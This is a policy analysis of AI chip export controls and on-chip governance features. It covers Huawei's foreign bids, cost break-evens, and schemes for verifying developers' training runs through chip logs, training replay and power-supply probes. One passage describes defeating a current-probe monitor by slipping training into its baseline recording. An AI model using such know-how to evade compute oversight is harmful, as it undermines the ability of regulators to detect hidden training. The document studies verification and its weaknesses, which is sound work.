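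Huizenga's text also includes a way to waive its requirements if one-sided rules stop making sense. Every year the Commerce Department would assess how competitive foreign AI chips were. It could waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if other export powers had not dealt with the problems caused by a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The text sets no number for a sufficient volume. Chinese chips make up about 4% of the world's new computing power, so the department would find it hard to justify a waiver now, but it might be able to by 2030.

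### The defence bill in December 2026

The Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July 2026 the managers of the Senate's version agreed to include it along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, a statement from a group that campaigns for these measures. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write into law President Trump's restrictions on exporting the most advanced AI chips to foreign adversaries, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The MATCH Act would make it harder for China to buy advanced chipmaking equipment from foreign suppliers.

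By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). When Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, committee lawmakers were still trying to get them into the final package, according to a Politico story quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The final text was due later that month, so the wording on deadlines, reporting and waivers could still change.

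The other two measures would affect how useful the location checks are. A firm ban on Blackwell sales gives Chinese buyers more reason to smuggle. After Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China by July, according to *Financial Times* reporting that Epoch AI cites. The MATCH Act would make it harder for Chinese factories to expand their output of memory and logic chips. If Congress passed the Chip Security Act without the MATCH Act, the checks might catch as many smuggled chips, but Huawei could replace those chips sooner.

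## Whether governance features push other countries towards Huawei

If compulsory checks make American chips less attractive, some foreign buyers can be expected to turn to Huawei. Huawei has offered Ascend chips outside China since 2025, so a few governments and companies have already faced that choice. None of them is known to have cited a location check, a licence or an off-switch on an American chip as a reason to prefer Huawei, but nobody had yet required them to accept such a feature. Nvidia announced its tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds only on 30 November 2026, after these buyers had begun weighing their options, and the Chip Security Act is not yet law. These cases can show what else influences buyers, and perhaps whether they feared checks in advance.

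### The Gulf and Thailand in 2025

In mid-2025 Huawei offered a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips to each of its prospective customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, according to a Bloomberg article on Advisor Perspectives. It kept the better 910C for Chinese firms and offered foreign customers only remote access to it, through a 384-chip system in China. A customer who accepted remote access would have depended on machines under Beijing's jurisdiction, and so would have lost more control than any location check would take away.

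None of these offers had led to a deal by July 2025. Buyers in the Emirates showed no interest, and the state of the Thai talks was unclear. One person described talks with Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority as advanced. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia had just made deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips over several years, hundreds of times as many as Huawei was offering.

The Gulf buyers' grievance against Washington was about licences. AI chips bound for the Gulf have needed American licences since 2023, and the Commerce Department had not yet approved shipments for deals that President Trump promoted in May. Some American officials wanted to approve them quickly, before Huawei could lock in customers. Others feared that the chips would benefit Beijing, and thought the United States could take its time because Huawei's offers were tiny.

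The Commerce Department authorised chip sales to the Emirati firm G42 and the Saudi firm Humain in November 2025, according to Lee (2026) in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*. The delay in approval had not led to any known sale of Huawei's Ascend chips in either country.

### Egypt's tender

In August 2026, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had answered an Egyptian government tender by offering 2,008 Ascend chips, including its best. Of these, 1,408 would come from the 950 series and train AI models. The other 600, either 950s or older 910Bs, would run finished models. Huawei planned to finish the project within 12 months. According to *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (Stan, 2026), this would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips, after more than a year of attempts.

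Huawei offered to build AI data centres in Egypt for military, surveillance and other government work, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *هواوي تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي* (2026). Its partner in the bid was iFlytek, a Chinese company on an American blacklist since 2019, and the two offered systems that would recognise people and vehicles using a national population database. When the Trump administration learned of the bid, the State Department contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about making a rival American offer.

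On 9 September, eight days after China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo, Egypt announced its first large AI data centre, a $1 billion project that would use Nvidia technology. Lee gives its capacity as 200 megawatts. It is probably the project for which Vodafone Business, Cassava Technologies and Elsewedy Electric had signed agreements the day before, although that one would start at only 20 megawatts (Williams, 2026, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*). Later that month, Egypt's communications ministry was preparing a broader agreement with Nvidia on computing, skills and startups (Whitehead, 2026, *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*).

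Egypt does not appear to have said what happened to Huawei's bid, so it could still buy Ascends for the government's own data centres. There is also no evidence that governance features pushed Egypt towards or away from Huawei. American AI companies had not previously treated Egypt as a target market, and American chips had needed US government approval for export there since 2023. Huawei offered a fast build and a package of surveillance software. Its bid also brought Egypt an American counter-offer within weeks, which gave Egypt good reason to welcome the bid regardless of its view of the chips.

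### Malaysia's two approaches to Huawei

Malaysia has considered Ascends twice. In May 2025 a deputy minister said that they would power a national AI programme. Malay Mail (2025) reported a plan for 3,000 Ascend-powered servers by 2026, while Bloomberg later reported about 3,000 chips. An AI server commonly holds eight chips, so the first figure would mean about eight times as many chips as the second. The deputy minister's office soon withdrew the remarks without explanation, shortly after Washington had warned companies against using Ascends, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). Huawei said it had sold no Ascends in Malaysia.

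In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei for a sovereign AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). Malaysia was considering the 910C rather than the newer 950 line, which was still in limited production (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports*). It had signed nothing and does not appear to have announced a choice since. If it chose Huawei, it would be the first foreign government known to pick Chinese AI chips over American ones.

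This is the best candidate for displacement, and there is some evidence about the government's motives. The project is meant to give Malaysia more control over national data. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said the country wants to do more than consume technology developed abroad. One person familiar with the discussions said the government regards the decision as purely commercial, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian translation of the Bloomberg report.

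None of these motives clearly suggests a fear of chip features. Malaysia could keep its data at home on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and a location check would disclose only that the chips were there. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would be harder to accept, because it also collects power and utilisation figures that a government might want to keep private, but there are no reports that Malaysia raised this concern.

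Other countries may resent restrictions on data-centre customers more than checks on chips. Tanner reports in *US tightens AI chip exports to data centres in SEA and Brazil* that Washington has issued a rule to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in Malaysia and four other countries. A Malaysian operator that lost Chinese tenants under this rule would probably not win them back by offering Huawei's Ascend chips, which those tenants can buy or rent in China. But a government might well want a second chip supplier if Washington decided who could rent space in its country's data centres.

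### Plans for South Korea and Latin America

Huawei was also reportedly preparing to launch its AI chips in South Korea in the last quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*). It was drawn by the country's rising demand for AI infrastructure, which leaves room for alternatives to Nvidia.

Huawei was considering putting Ascend chips in its own cloud in Latin America. Mark Chen, who heads that cloud business, gave no timeline and said that the 950 family was "still in the early stages" of deployment in China (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Customers could rent computing power without importing chips, so Huawei could enter the market without winning a government tender. Neither plan has a named buyer, so we can't assess why a buyer would choose Huawei.

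### What American warnings do to buyers

Buyers also risk American penalties for using Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said that using the chips "anywhere in the world" could violate American export controls. It argued that American law covers the chips, even when a Chinese company sells them to a Malaysian one, because Huawei relies on American technology to produce them. After Beijing objected, the department removed the words "anywhere in the world", but its guidance still warned of penalties for using the 910B, 910C or 910D without approval.

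China's commerce ministry responded that it could take legal action against anyone who helped carry out the American measures, according to *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips* (Lim, 2025). A company that does business in both countries could therefore get into legal trouble in the United States for using Ascend chips, and in China for publicly following Washington's instructions not to use them.

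The American warning makes Ascends riskier to buy, which discourages countries from switching to Huawei. It may have contributed to Malaysia's retreat in 2025, though Malaysia gave no reason. Because some buyers may have avoided Huawei for fear of penalties, its poor sales are weak evidence that buyers would tolerate checks on American chips. Malaysia's renewed interest in the 910C, one of the three chips in the guidance, suggests that this fear does not always deter buyers. Egypt's case is less clear, because the 950 is not one of those three chips and Al-Eqtisadiah could not establish whether American officials had raised the warning in Cairo.

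### China's refusal of the H20

The closest thing to a direct test came in July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that such chips could track their users' location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied there were any backdoors. The summons came weeks after the Trump administration reversed its restriction on H20 sales.

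China then turned the H20 down, and has since held back imports of the more powerful H200 as well.

CSIS treats the H20 dispute as an early example of how embedded security features can provoke a backlash. But nobody has shown that the H20 had a tracking or shutdown feature. The Chip Security Act had been before Congress since May, and talk of future features was enough to support an accusation against a chip not known to have them. Leaving such features out therefore does not protect Nvidia from suspicion. The dispute is also a poor measure of how much a real feature would reduce sales.

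Beijing had another reason to refuse the chips, since it wants customers for Huawei and other Chinese designers. This motive is hard to separate from security concerns, because distrust of foreign chips is a reason to build a domestic industry, and security warnings help a government promote one. The behaviour of Chinese companies is clearer evidence. They rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, where the foreign owners can cut them off at any time, and some buy smuggled Nvidia chips at considerable legal risk. They would have much less reason to do either if they believed Washington was likely to disable their chips. Nvidia's legal sales stayed low mainly because of Beijing, and industrial policy explains this at least as well as suspicion of the chips does.

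The case is therefore weak evidence about Egypt or Malaysia, which have no Huawei of their own to protect. A closer parallel for them may be the F-35 fighter. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have cancelled or reconsidered purchases, partly because of concern about American control through embedded software. Rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy also contributed. Buyers wary of the US government need not choose China, and CSIS expects chip firms in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit. If those countries' governments joined the regime, it would still cover the sales that moved to their firms.

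### How much value a check would have to destroy

Epoch AI's prices allow a rough estimate of how much buyers would have to dislike a feature before Huawei became the better purchase. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and can perform 13,500 teraflops, or trillions of operations a second, on 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, which can perform 2,000. The B300 therefore provides 0.34 teraflops per dollar and the 950DT 0.10. The two are equal when a feature destroys this share of the B300's value to the buyer:

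loss at break-even = 1 − (0.10 ÷ 0.34) ≈ 70%

The two chips tie, however, on memory bandwidth per dollar. The B300 moves 8 terabytes a second and the 950DT moves 4 at half the price, so each provides 0.2 gigabytes a second per dollar. For a job that depends only on bandwidth, as generating answers often does, any value the B300 lost to governance features would tip the choice to Huawei.

The tie depends on an Ascend price that Epoch AI had to assume. The table shows how much the result changes at about $37,000, the price Huawei was reportedly charging in China in September.

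| Measure | Price of the 950DT | B300, per dollar | 950DT, per dollar | Loss at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | $20,000 (assumed) | 0.34 teraflops | 0.10 teraflops | 70% |
| 4-bit arithmetic | $37,000 (reported) | 0.34 teraflops | 0.05 teraflops | 84% |
| Memory bandwidth | $20,000 (assumed) | 0.20 GB/s | 0.20 GB/s | None |
| Memory bandwidth | $37,000 (reported) | 0.20 GB/s | 0.11 GB/s | 46% |

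Huawei might charge foreign buyers less to win a first customer, so neither price is certain. Nvidia's better software widens its advantage in practice. The calculation also leaves out electricity and networking.

If all 2,008 chips in Egypt's tender were 950DTs, they would cost about $40 million at Epoch AI's assumed price. Matching their 4-bit arithmetic would take about 300 B300s, costing $12 million, and matching their memory bandwidth would take about 1,000 B300s, costing $40 million. Unless Huawei offered a steep discount, price would not have been a reason to choose it.

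A location check costs too little to matter in this comparison. CSIS estimates that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS's estimate for the whole system is much lower. Even at the top of CSIS's range, the firmware and servers would cost less than $14 a chip in the first year if spread over only a million exported chips, or about 0.03% of the price of a B300.

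Fear of a shutdown could reduce the chips' value to buyers much more. A buyer who saw a 10% chance that Washington would disable the chips on arrival would value them about 10% less, far below the 70% drop needed to justify switching to Huawei. But a shutdown could also stop hospitals or police systems from working. If the total loss were ten times the price of the chips, a 7% chance of a shutdown would be enough. Governments buying for military or police use, as Egypt was, are the most likely to reason this way. Their worry is a strong argument against exporting chips with an off-switch, but they would have much less to fear from a location check that leaves the chip running.

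### How few chips Huawei can spare

Buyers who prefer Huawei can switch only if it has chips to export. In 2025, Chinese demand exceeded a million AI chips, and Huawei had no 910Cs to spare for export. Its output has since grown, and it can now offer its best chips abroad. But the rapid price rises in September suggest that demand in China still exceeds supply.

The Egyptian order would take about 0.13% of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Malaysia's order would be larger, at about 2% of Huawei's output for the year if Malaysia spent its entire budget on 910Cs at $20,000 each. That would buy about 25,000 chips, or roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents. The real number would be smaller, because the budget presumably has to pay for more than chips.

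While Huawei is short of memory, chips it sold to Malaysia would mostly be ones that Chinese customers would otherwise have bought, and Nvidia could probably sell the chips Malaysia turned down to someone else. This displacement is close to harmless if the concern is Chinese frontier developers.

The longer-term effect could be more serious. Adeli (2026) argues in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* that a government that builds its data centres around Ascends may also take Huawei's software, maintenance and later generations of chips. It would then be an established customer when Huawei had more chips to sell. Small orders matter mostly for this reason, and how much they matter depends on when Chinese factories overcome the memory shortage. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told lawmakers in 2025 that the United States "shouldn't take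 too much comfort" in China's low output, because China had global ambitions.

### Location checks in place of licences

Supporters of location checks, such as the Center for AI Safety, reply that the checks could win back customers whom export restrictions drive away. A licensing officer has to judge before shipment whether a buyer in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia will pass chips on to China. If the officer can't tell, the safe choice is to delay or refuse. With a location check, the officer could approve a first batch, check whether the chips stayed where they were supposed to be, and release more if they did.

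The Gulf's experience in 2025 partly supports this argument, since licences delayed very large orders there while Huawei was looking for customers. But part of the officials' concern was that the chips would benefit Beijing, and a chip in Abu Dhabi can do that if a Chinese company rents it. A location check can replace the part of a licence that guards against diversion, but conditions about customers and uses would still have to be enforced another way.

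The US government also has other ways to speed up exports. Adeli reports that in July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the United Arab Emirates into the same export group as close American allies, so G42 no longer had to apply for individual licences. Adeli attributes this to negotiation between governments and does not credit any feature of the chips.

Officials might not relax licensing once they had the checks. According to CSIS, the original Chip Security Act let the Commerce Secretary recommend changes to export rules if companies complied, but did not require any changes. A foreign buyer could therefore face both licensing and the check, which would give it more reason than before to consider Huawei. CSIS prefers a voluntary arrangement in which buyers who agree to verification get American chips on simpler terms. Buyers who objected could go through ordinary licensing, so the check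 itself would not drive anyone away.

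## Using chips to hold Western AI developers to rules

China's chip output matters little if the aim is to make OpenAI, Google or Anthropic follow safety rules, because these companies do not depend on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of the five largest American developers had at the end of 2025, and none of the estimates includes Huawei chips.

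| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's own, some Nvidia |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon's Trainium2 (about half, by power use), Nvidia, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Nvidia, AMD |
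| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | Nvidia |

Together, these developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at around 20 million in May 2026, so a rule for these developers could exempt most of the world's AI chips.

The rule would have to cover more than Nvidia's chips, though. Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in chips it designs itself, according to Epoch AI. If the Google and Meta labs have the same mix of chips as their parent companies, an Nvidia-only rule would miss at least 30% of the five developers' computing power. That share is likely to grow, because OpenAI has agreed to use chips from AMD and Amazon and is having its own chip made with Broadcom. Anthropic plans to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD capacity, according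 to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). But these chip designers are all American, so one federal law could cover them.

AI developers often do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of them from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. A rule that applied only to developers would leave out the cloud companies that physically control the chips.

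Old chips are less of a problem here than elsewhere, because the leading developers are adding computing power so fast. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing power to more than triple in 2026. If it does, at least two thirds of the company's computing power at the end of the year will be less than a year old. A feature built into every new chip could therefore reach most of a frontier developer's computing power long before it reached most of the world's.

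### From a chip's memory to an inspector's finding

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit worked out how an inspector could use chips to check what a developer has trained. The scheme relies on a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. A large model's weights are spread over many chips, each holding part of them in its memory.

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly pauses work and copies the weights in memory to the developer's own storage. The chip also records a hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy.
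2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights at intervals. It gives the inspector hashes of the transcript, which commit it to one account without revealing its secrets.
3. The inspector picks chips at random from a register of owners, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
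4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching weights and declare which training run they came from.
5. The two sides load the transcript onto a neutral cluster with no outside connection and repeat a few short stretches of the training. If the transcript is genuine, each stretch should end very close to the next saved copy of the weights.
6. Programs on the same cluster check the run against the rule, which might limit its total computing, forbid some kinds of data or set a maximum score on a test of dangerous skills.

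The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. A developer who trained a model in secret would fail at the fourth step because it would have no honest training run to account for the hash on its chips.

The inspector does not need to examine many chips. Take a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, one of the sizes for which Shavit gives figures. A developer who spread that much training over a whole year would need about 4,030 H100s, or 0.23% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. Shavit assumes that each chip saves its weights every ten days on average, so about 95% of the chips in the run would have done so in the past month. A chip picked at random would then have about a 0.22% chance of holding evidence. For a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip during the year, the inspector needs this many:

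chips to inspect = log(1 − 0.9) ÷ log(1 − 0.0022) ≈ 1,050

Shavit expects that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. The calculation applies to training runs that reach at least twice the limit, because weights saved before a run reaches the limit are not evidence of a violation.

The fifth step is the least secure because it requires a test that only the original transcript can pass. Shavit calls this an open problem, and researchers had already fooled an earlier test of the same kind. The chips can also be used for other work, such as climate modelling, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from AI training, so Shavit would exempt some chips from logging.

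### What researchers have built since 2023

The replay in the fifth step now works on small models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records every update to a model in a signed chain and replays about 1% of the updates to check them. In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or swap enough training data to matter. It made each training step up to 19% longer in the main tests, and Shavit had warned that developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%.

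Liu and Sharma wanted to make research papers easier to trust, and their software certifies only runs that a developer chooses to record, so a secret run would leave no certificate. The software also relies on disguised code that the developer supposedly cannot forge, rather than on secure hardware. A regulator would still need something like Shavit's chip logs to learn of undeclared runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that these logs are one to five years away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests taking the samples from the network cables between chips, which would not require changing the chips.

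Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, looked for secret training from outside the chip by clamping a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recording 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work (answering prompts and sitting idle) and used it to flag anything different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training using five methods. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds.

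The same study describes a way to defeat the probe. The inspector must first record what permitted work looks like, and a dishonest operator can train during that recording. When Kimpson slipped 18 windows of training in among 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor failed to detect any of one kind of disguised training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

False alarms could also be a problem. The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 an hour, though the rate is very uncertain because it rests on one alarm. An inspector could ignore isolated alarms, since a big training run should set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, but nobody knows yet how well that would work in a real data centre.

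A probe needs no help from the chip's designer, so a regulator could use it on old chips, and in principle on an Ascend.

### What chip records could add to actual laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. Illinois's SB 315 will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to a July 2026 note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

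Chip records are of little use for checking compliance with most of these duties. A log of weights cannot show whether a published framework is good or whether a chatbot helped someone plan an attack. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring of training may not suit regimes based on legal liability or on reports under company safety frameworks, and the state laws are roughly of this kind.

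California also doesn't need a meter to know which companies SB 53 covers. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do that many in about 16 hours at full speed. A meter would be more useful for a smaller company near the threshold because, as Ansari points out, the compute rules in the United States, the European Union and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

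The Illinois audit is the best match for Shavit's scheme. An AI auditor can't assume that a developer's list of training runs is complete, just as a financial auditor doesn't assume that a company's list of accounts is complete. The AI auditor could check the list against a random sample of chips. But on the CNAS timescale, chips with new features would arrive in mid-2028 at the earliest, so the first audits will have to be done without them.

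The federal proposals differ more in what they would need. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Senator John Kennedy planned a bill to make developers build a shutdown mechanism into their systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders has one that would ban artificial superintelligence (Stanciuc, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, 2026).

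| Rule | What it would ask of developers | What chip features could add |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports | A check that no large training run is missing from a company's reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit | A random sample for the auditor |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Evaluators on site, possible limits on capability growth | A measure of the computing behind each new model |
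| Kennedy's bill | A shutdown mechanism | Little, unless someone other than the developer must be able to use it |
| Sanders's bill | No superintelligence | A way to find secret training |

A limit on capability growth would be hard to enforce with chips alone, because better algorithms could raise capabilities while the chips' meters showed no increase in computation. Evaluators would have to test the models directly. Once they had access to the data center, they could also attach probes to measure electrical current, without waiting for new chips.

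A developer can already stop a model on computers it controls, so Kennedy's idea doesn't require a chip with an off-switch there. But Anthropic's models also run on services operated by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may lack operational control over such computers. A working shutdown rule would need to bind those cloud companies. It could do that by contract or by law, without giving anyone the power to disable the chips.

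### Whether ordinary inspection is enough

One objection to using chips to hold Western developers to rules is that the chip features would add a new security risk to collect information that a subpoena could obtain. The frontier developers are a handful of easily identified companies, and a state can fine them, demand their records and question their staff under oath.

Much of this objection comes from *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Ball writes that because so few firms build frontier systems, the state can use the law to follow their work without greatly expanding its capacity. Ball argues that domestic on-chip monitoring would be at least "a government-mandated security vulnerability in all frontier AI computing hardware", and at worst a means to watch everything the chips do. Chinese hackers have already exploited a similar mandate,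 getting into American telephone networks partly through wiretap access that federal law had required the companies to build. Ball also fears that monitoring would push some AI use into an underground market.

These dangers depend on what the feature does. Ball has in mind a device that examines computations for malicious use. Shavit's firmware would only save copies of the model's weights at intervals, and the developer would keep them. This is much less like a wiretap, but thieves would still target firmware that copies a company's most valuable secret out of memory.

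Cloud companies' records strengthen the objection. These companies already log how many chips a customer used, of which type, for how long and how the chips were connected, so that they can bill for them. Ansari rates this as deployable today. Microsoft's records could therefore be used to check what OpenAI reports. The method works less well for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI because their parent companies own most or all of their chips, so the records would come from the company under investigation.

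Supporters of chip features can answer that ordinary inspection is too slow. If OpenAI devoted a tenth of its end-2025 computing power to training one model and got 40% of the chips' theoretical speed, the run would reach 10^26 operations in about 17 days, and a yearly audit might come months later. But Shavit's inspections also come after training, since they are designed to catch a run within about a month of its end. Only continuous monitoring, such as Kimpson's probe, could raise an alarm during training.

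Detecting secret projects is a better reason for chip features. A company can train a model and use it internally without announcing it, and an investigator cannot demand documents about a project nobody outside has heard of. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of it went on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*), so there is a lot of room for such projects. Whistleblowers may report a hidden project, but a state cannot count on someone speaking up. The neutral cluster also helps keep the weights and data secret, because an inspector can check a run without seeing them.

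Data centres abroad are also harder to check, because an inspector from Illinois has no right to enter a building in Abu Dhabi. Illinois can still demand records from an American company that rents space there, but it has to take them largely on trust. A signed log from the chip would provide independent evidence. However, someone would still have to examine the hardware for tampering, and the chip's owner might be a foreign firm.

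A weak inspectorate is the problem that chip features would do least to solve. Ball says that BIS, the export-control bureau, lacks money and runs on outdated computers, even though both parties support its work. Random sampling would save such an agency labour, since a single inspector could cover OpenAI. But the agency would also need a neutral computing cluster and people who can spot a forged transcript, both of which are harder to find than someone who can read serial numbers.

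Better detection also achieves little if the penalty is small. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is 0.002% of that. Higher fines and access to cloud records would probably do more to enforce the current state laws than any chip feature. Chip features would matter more if Congress passed a binding limit on training, because a developer would then have a strong reason to hide a training run and could do so on a small share of its chips.

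### Moving to Ascend, or to chips without logs

A developer that switched to Huawei chips to escape the rules would gain little legally, because a company in San Francisco has to obey California law whatever chips it uses. The switch would only remove the evidence that governed chips provide.

A complete switch to Chinese chips is also impossible for now. OpenAI had about twice as much computing power at the end of 2025 as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026 will provide, and only a little over half of Huawei's output is suitable for training. The developer would also have to rewrite much of its software and outbid Chinese customers. Importing Huawei's Ascend chips would risk American penalties, and renting them in China would put the developer's most valuable models within Beijing's reach.

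Hiding one run would take far fewer chips, since about 6,300 Ascend 950s could perform 10^26 operations in a year at full theoretical speed. Public documents might not reveal a quiet move to such chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that Epoch AI's database gives the training hardware for only 38% of notable closed models. But an American company that wanted to cheat could more easily use Western-designed chips that keep no logs.

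If a regulator exempted 1% of OpenAI's end-2025 computing power for teaching, small experiments or scientific work, the exempt chips could do 10^26 operations in a little over two months at full speed. Training today's frontier models takes more computing than that, so a frontier training run would be harder to hide. Still, the size of the exemptions matters far more for holding Western developers to rules than the number of chips Huawei makes. A regulator could keep exempt chips in small, separate groups, or require cloud companies to report any customer who rents many of them.

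### Open-weight models from elsewhere

Chip rules for Western developers do not apply to a model that a Chinese company trains on its own chips and then publishes. Anyone can download these open-weight models for free, and the best of them are not far behind closed models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* cites an October 2026 finding that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. The top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

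If a rule stopped every Western developer from training a model with some dangerous hacking skill, it might therefore be only about half a year before an open model had that skill. The delay could be longer if Chinese developers rely on distilling Western models, and shorter if they get more chips. How far such restraint would set the West back in competition with China is a separate question.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, little can be done to control how the model is used. According to *The Closing Window*, the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. As Ball notes, a user can often remove a model's safeguards with very little computing, and the original developer cannot monitor what happens next.

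Governed chips could still help an inspector recognise a forbidden published model running on them in an American data centre. The model's weights are public, so the inspector could compare them with a sample from a chip's memory. The inspector would have to test for close resemblance, not just compare hashes, because even slight retraining changes a hash completely.

Using chips to enforce rules would work for large cloud companies but not for everyone with a few chips in an office. Ball accepts that on-chip monitoring could police the use of open models when their developers can't, but rejects it because of the surveillance involved. Shavit likewise leaves personal computers out of the scheme and considers it unethical to police what people run on them.

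## Whether one-sided rules handicap the West in a race with China

American AI companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead in AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, quotes a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was inclined to support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

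The objection that one-sided rules handicap the West is easiest to test by comparing the delay they cause with the West's lead, both in months. The West loses its lead only if a rule delays Western developers by more than that lead plus any delay the rule causes in China. The chip feature that enforces the rule causes some of the Western delay, and the rule itself can cause far more.

### What the feature itself costs

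Location checks and Kimpson's external probe barely slow a chip, and off-switches would probably slow it only slightly, since they need so little space. Confidential computing, which encrypts data on their way to and from the chip, slows jobs more when they move a lot of data for each calculation. Recording a training run for later replay can also slow it, adding up to 19% to the time for each step in Liu and Sharma's main tests.

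A loss of speed can be converted into a loss of time. Suppose a feature takes 10% of a chip's speed. The developer now has only as much computing power as it would otherwise have had a little earlier, and the faster computing power grows, the shorter that interval is:

years lost = ln(1 ÷ share of speed kept) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

If computing power triples each year, losing 10% of it causes a delay of ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln 3, or about 0.096 years (five weeks). At the 4.2-fold yearly growth McGuire gives for frontier training runs, the delay is just under four weeks. The growth expected at OpenAI in 2026 is similar, so the table uses both rates and adds a slower one for comparison.

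| Effect of the feature | Doubling each year | Tripling each year | 4.2-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of speed lost | 5 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| 5% of speed lost | 27 days | 17 days | 13 days |
| 10% of speed lost | 55 days | 35 days | 27 days |
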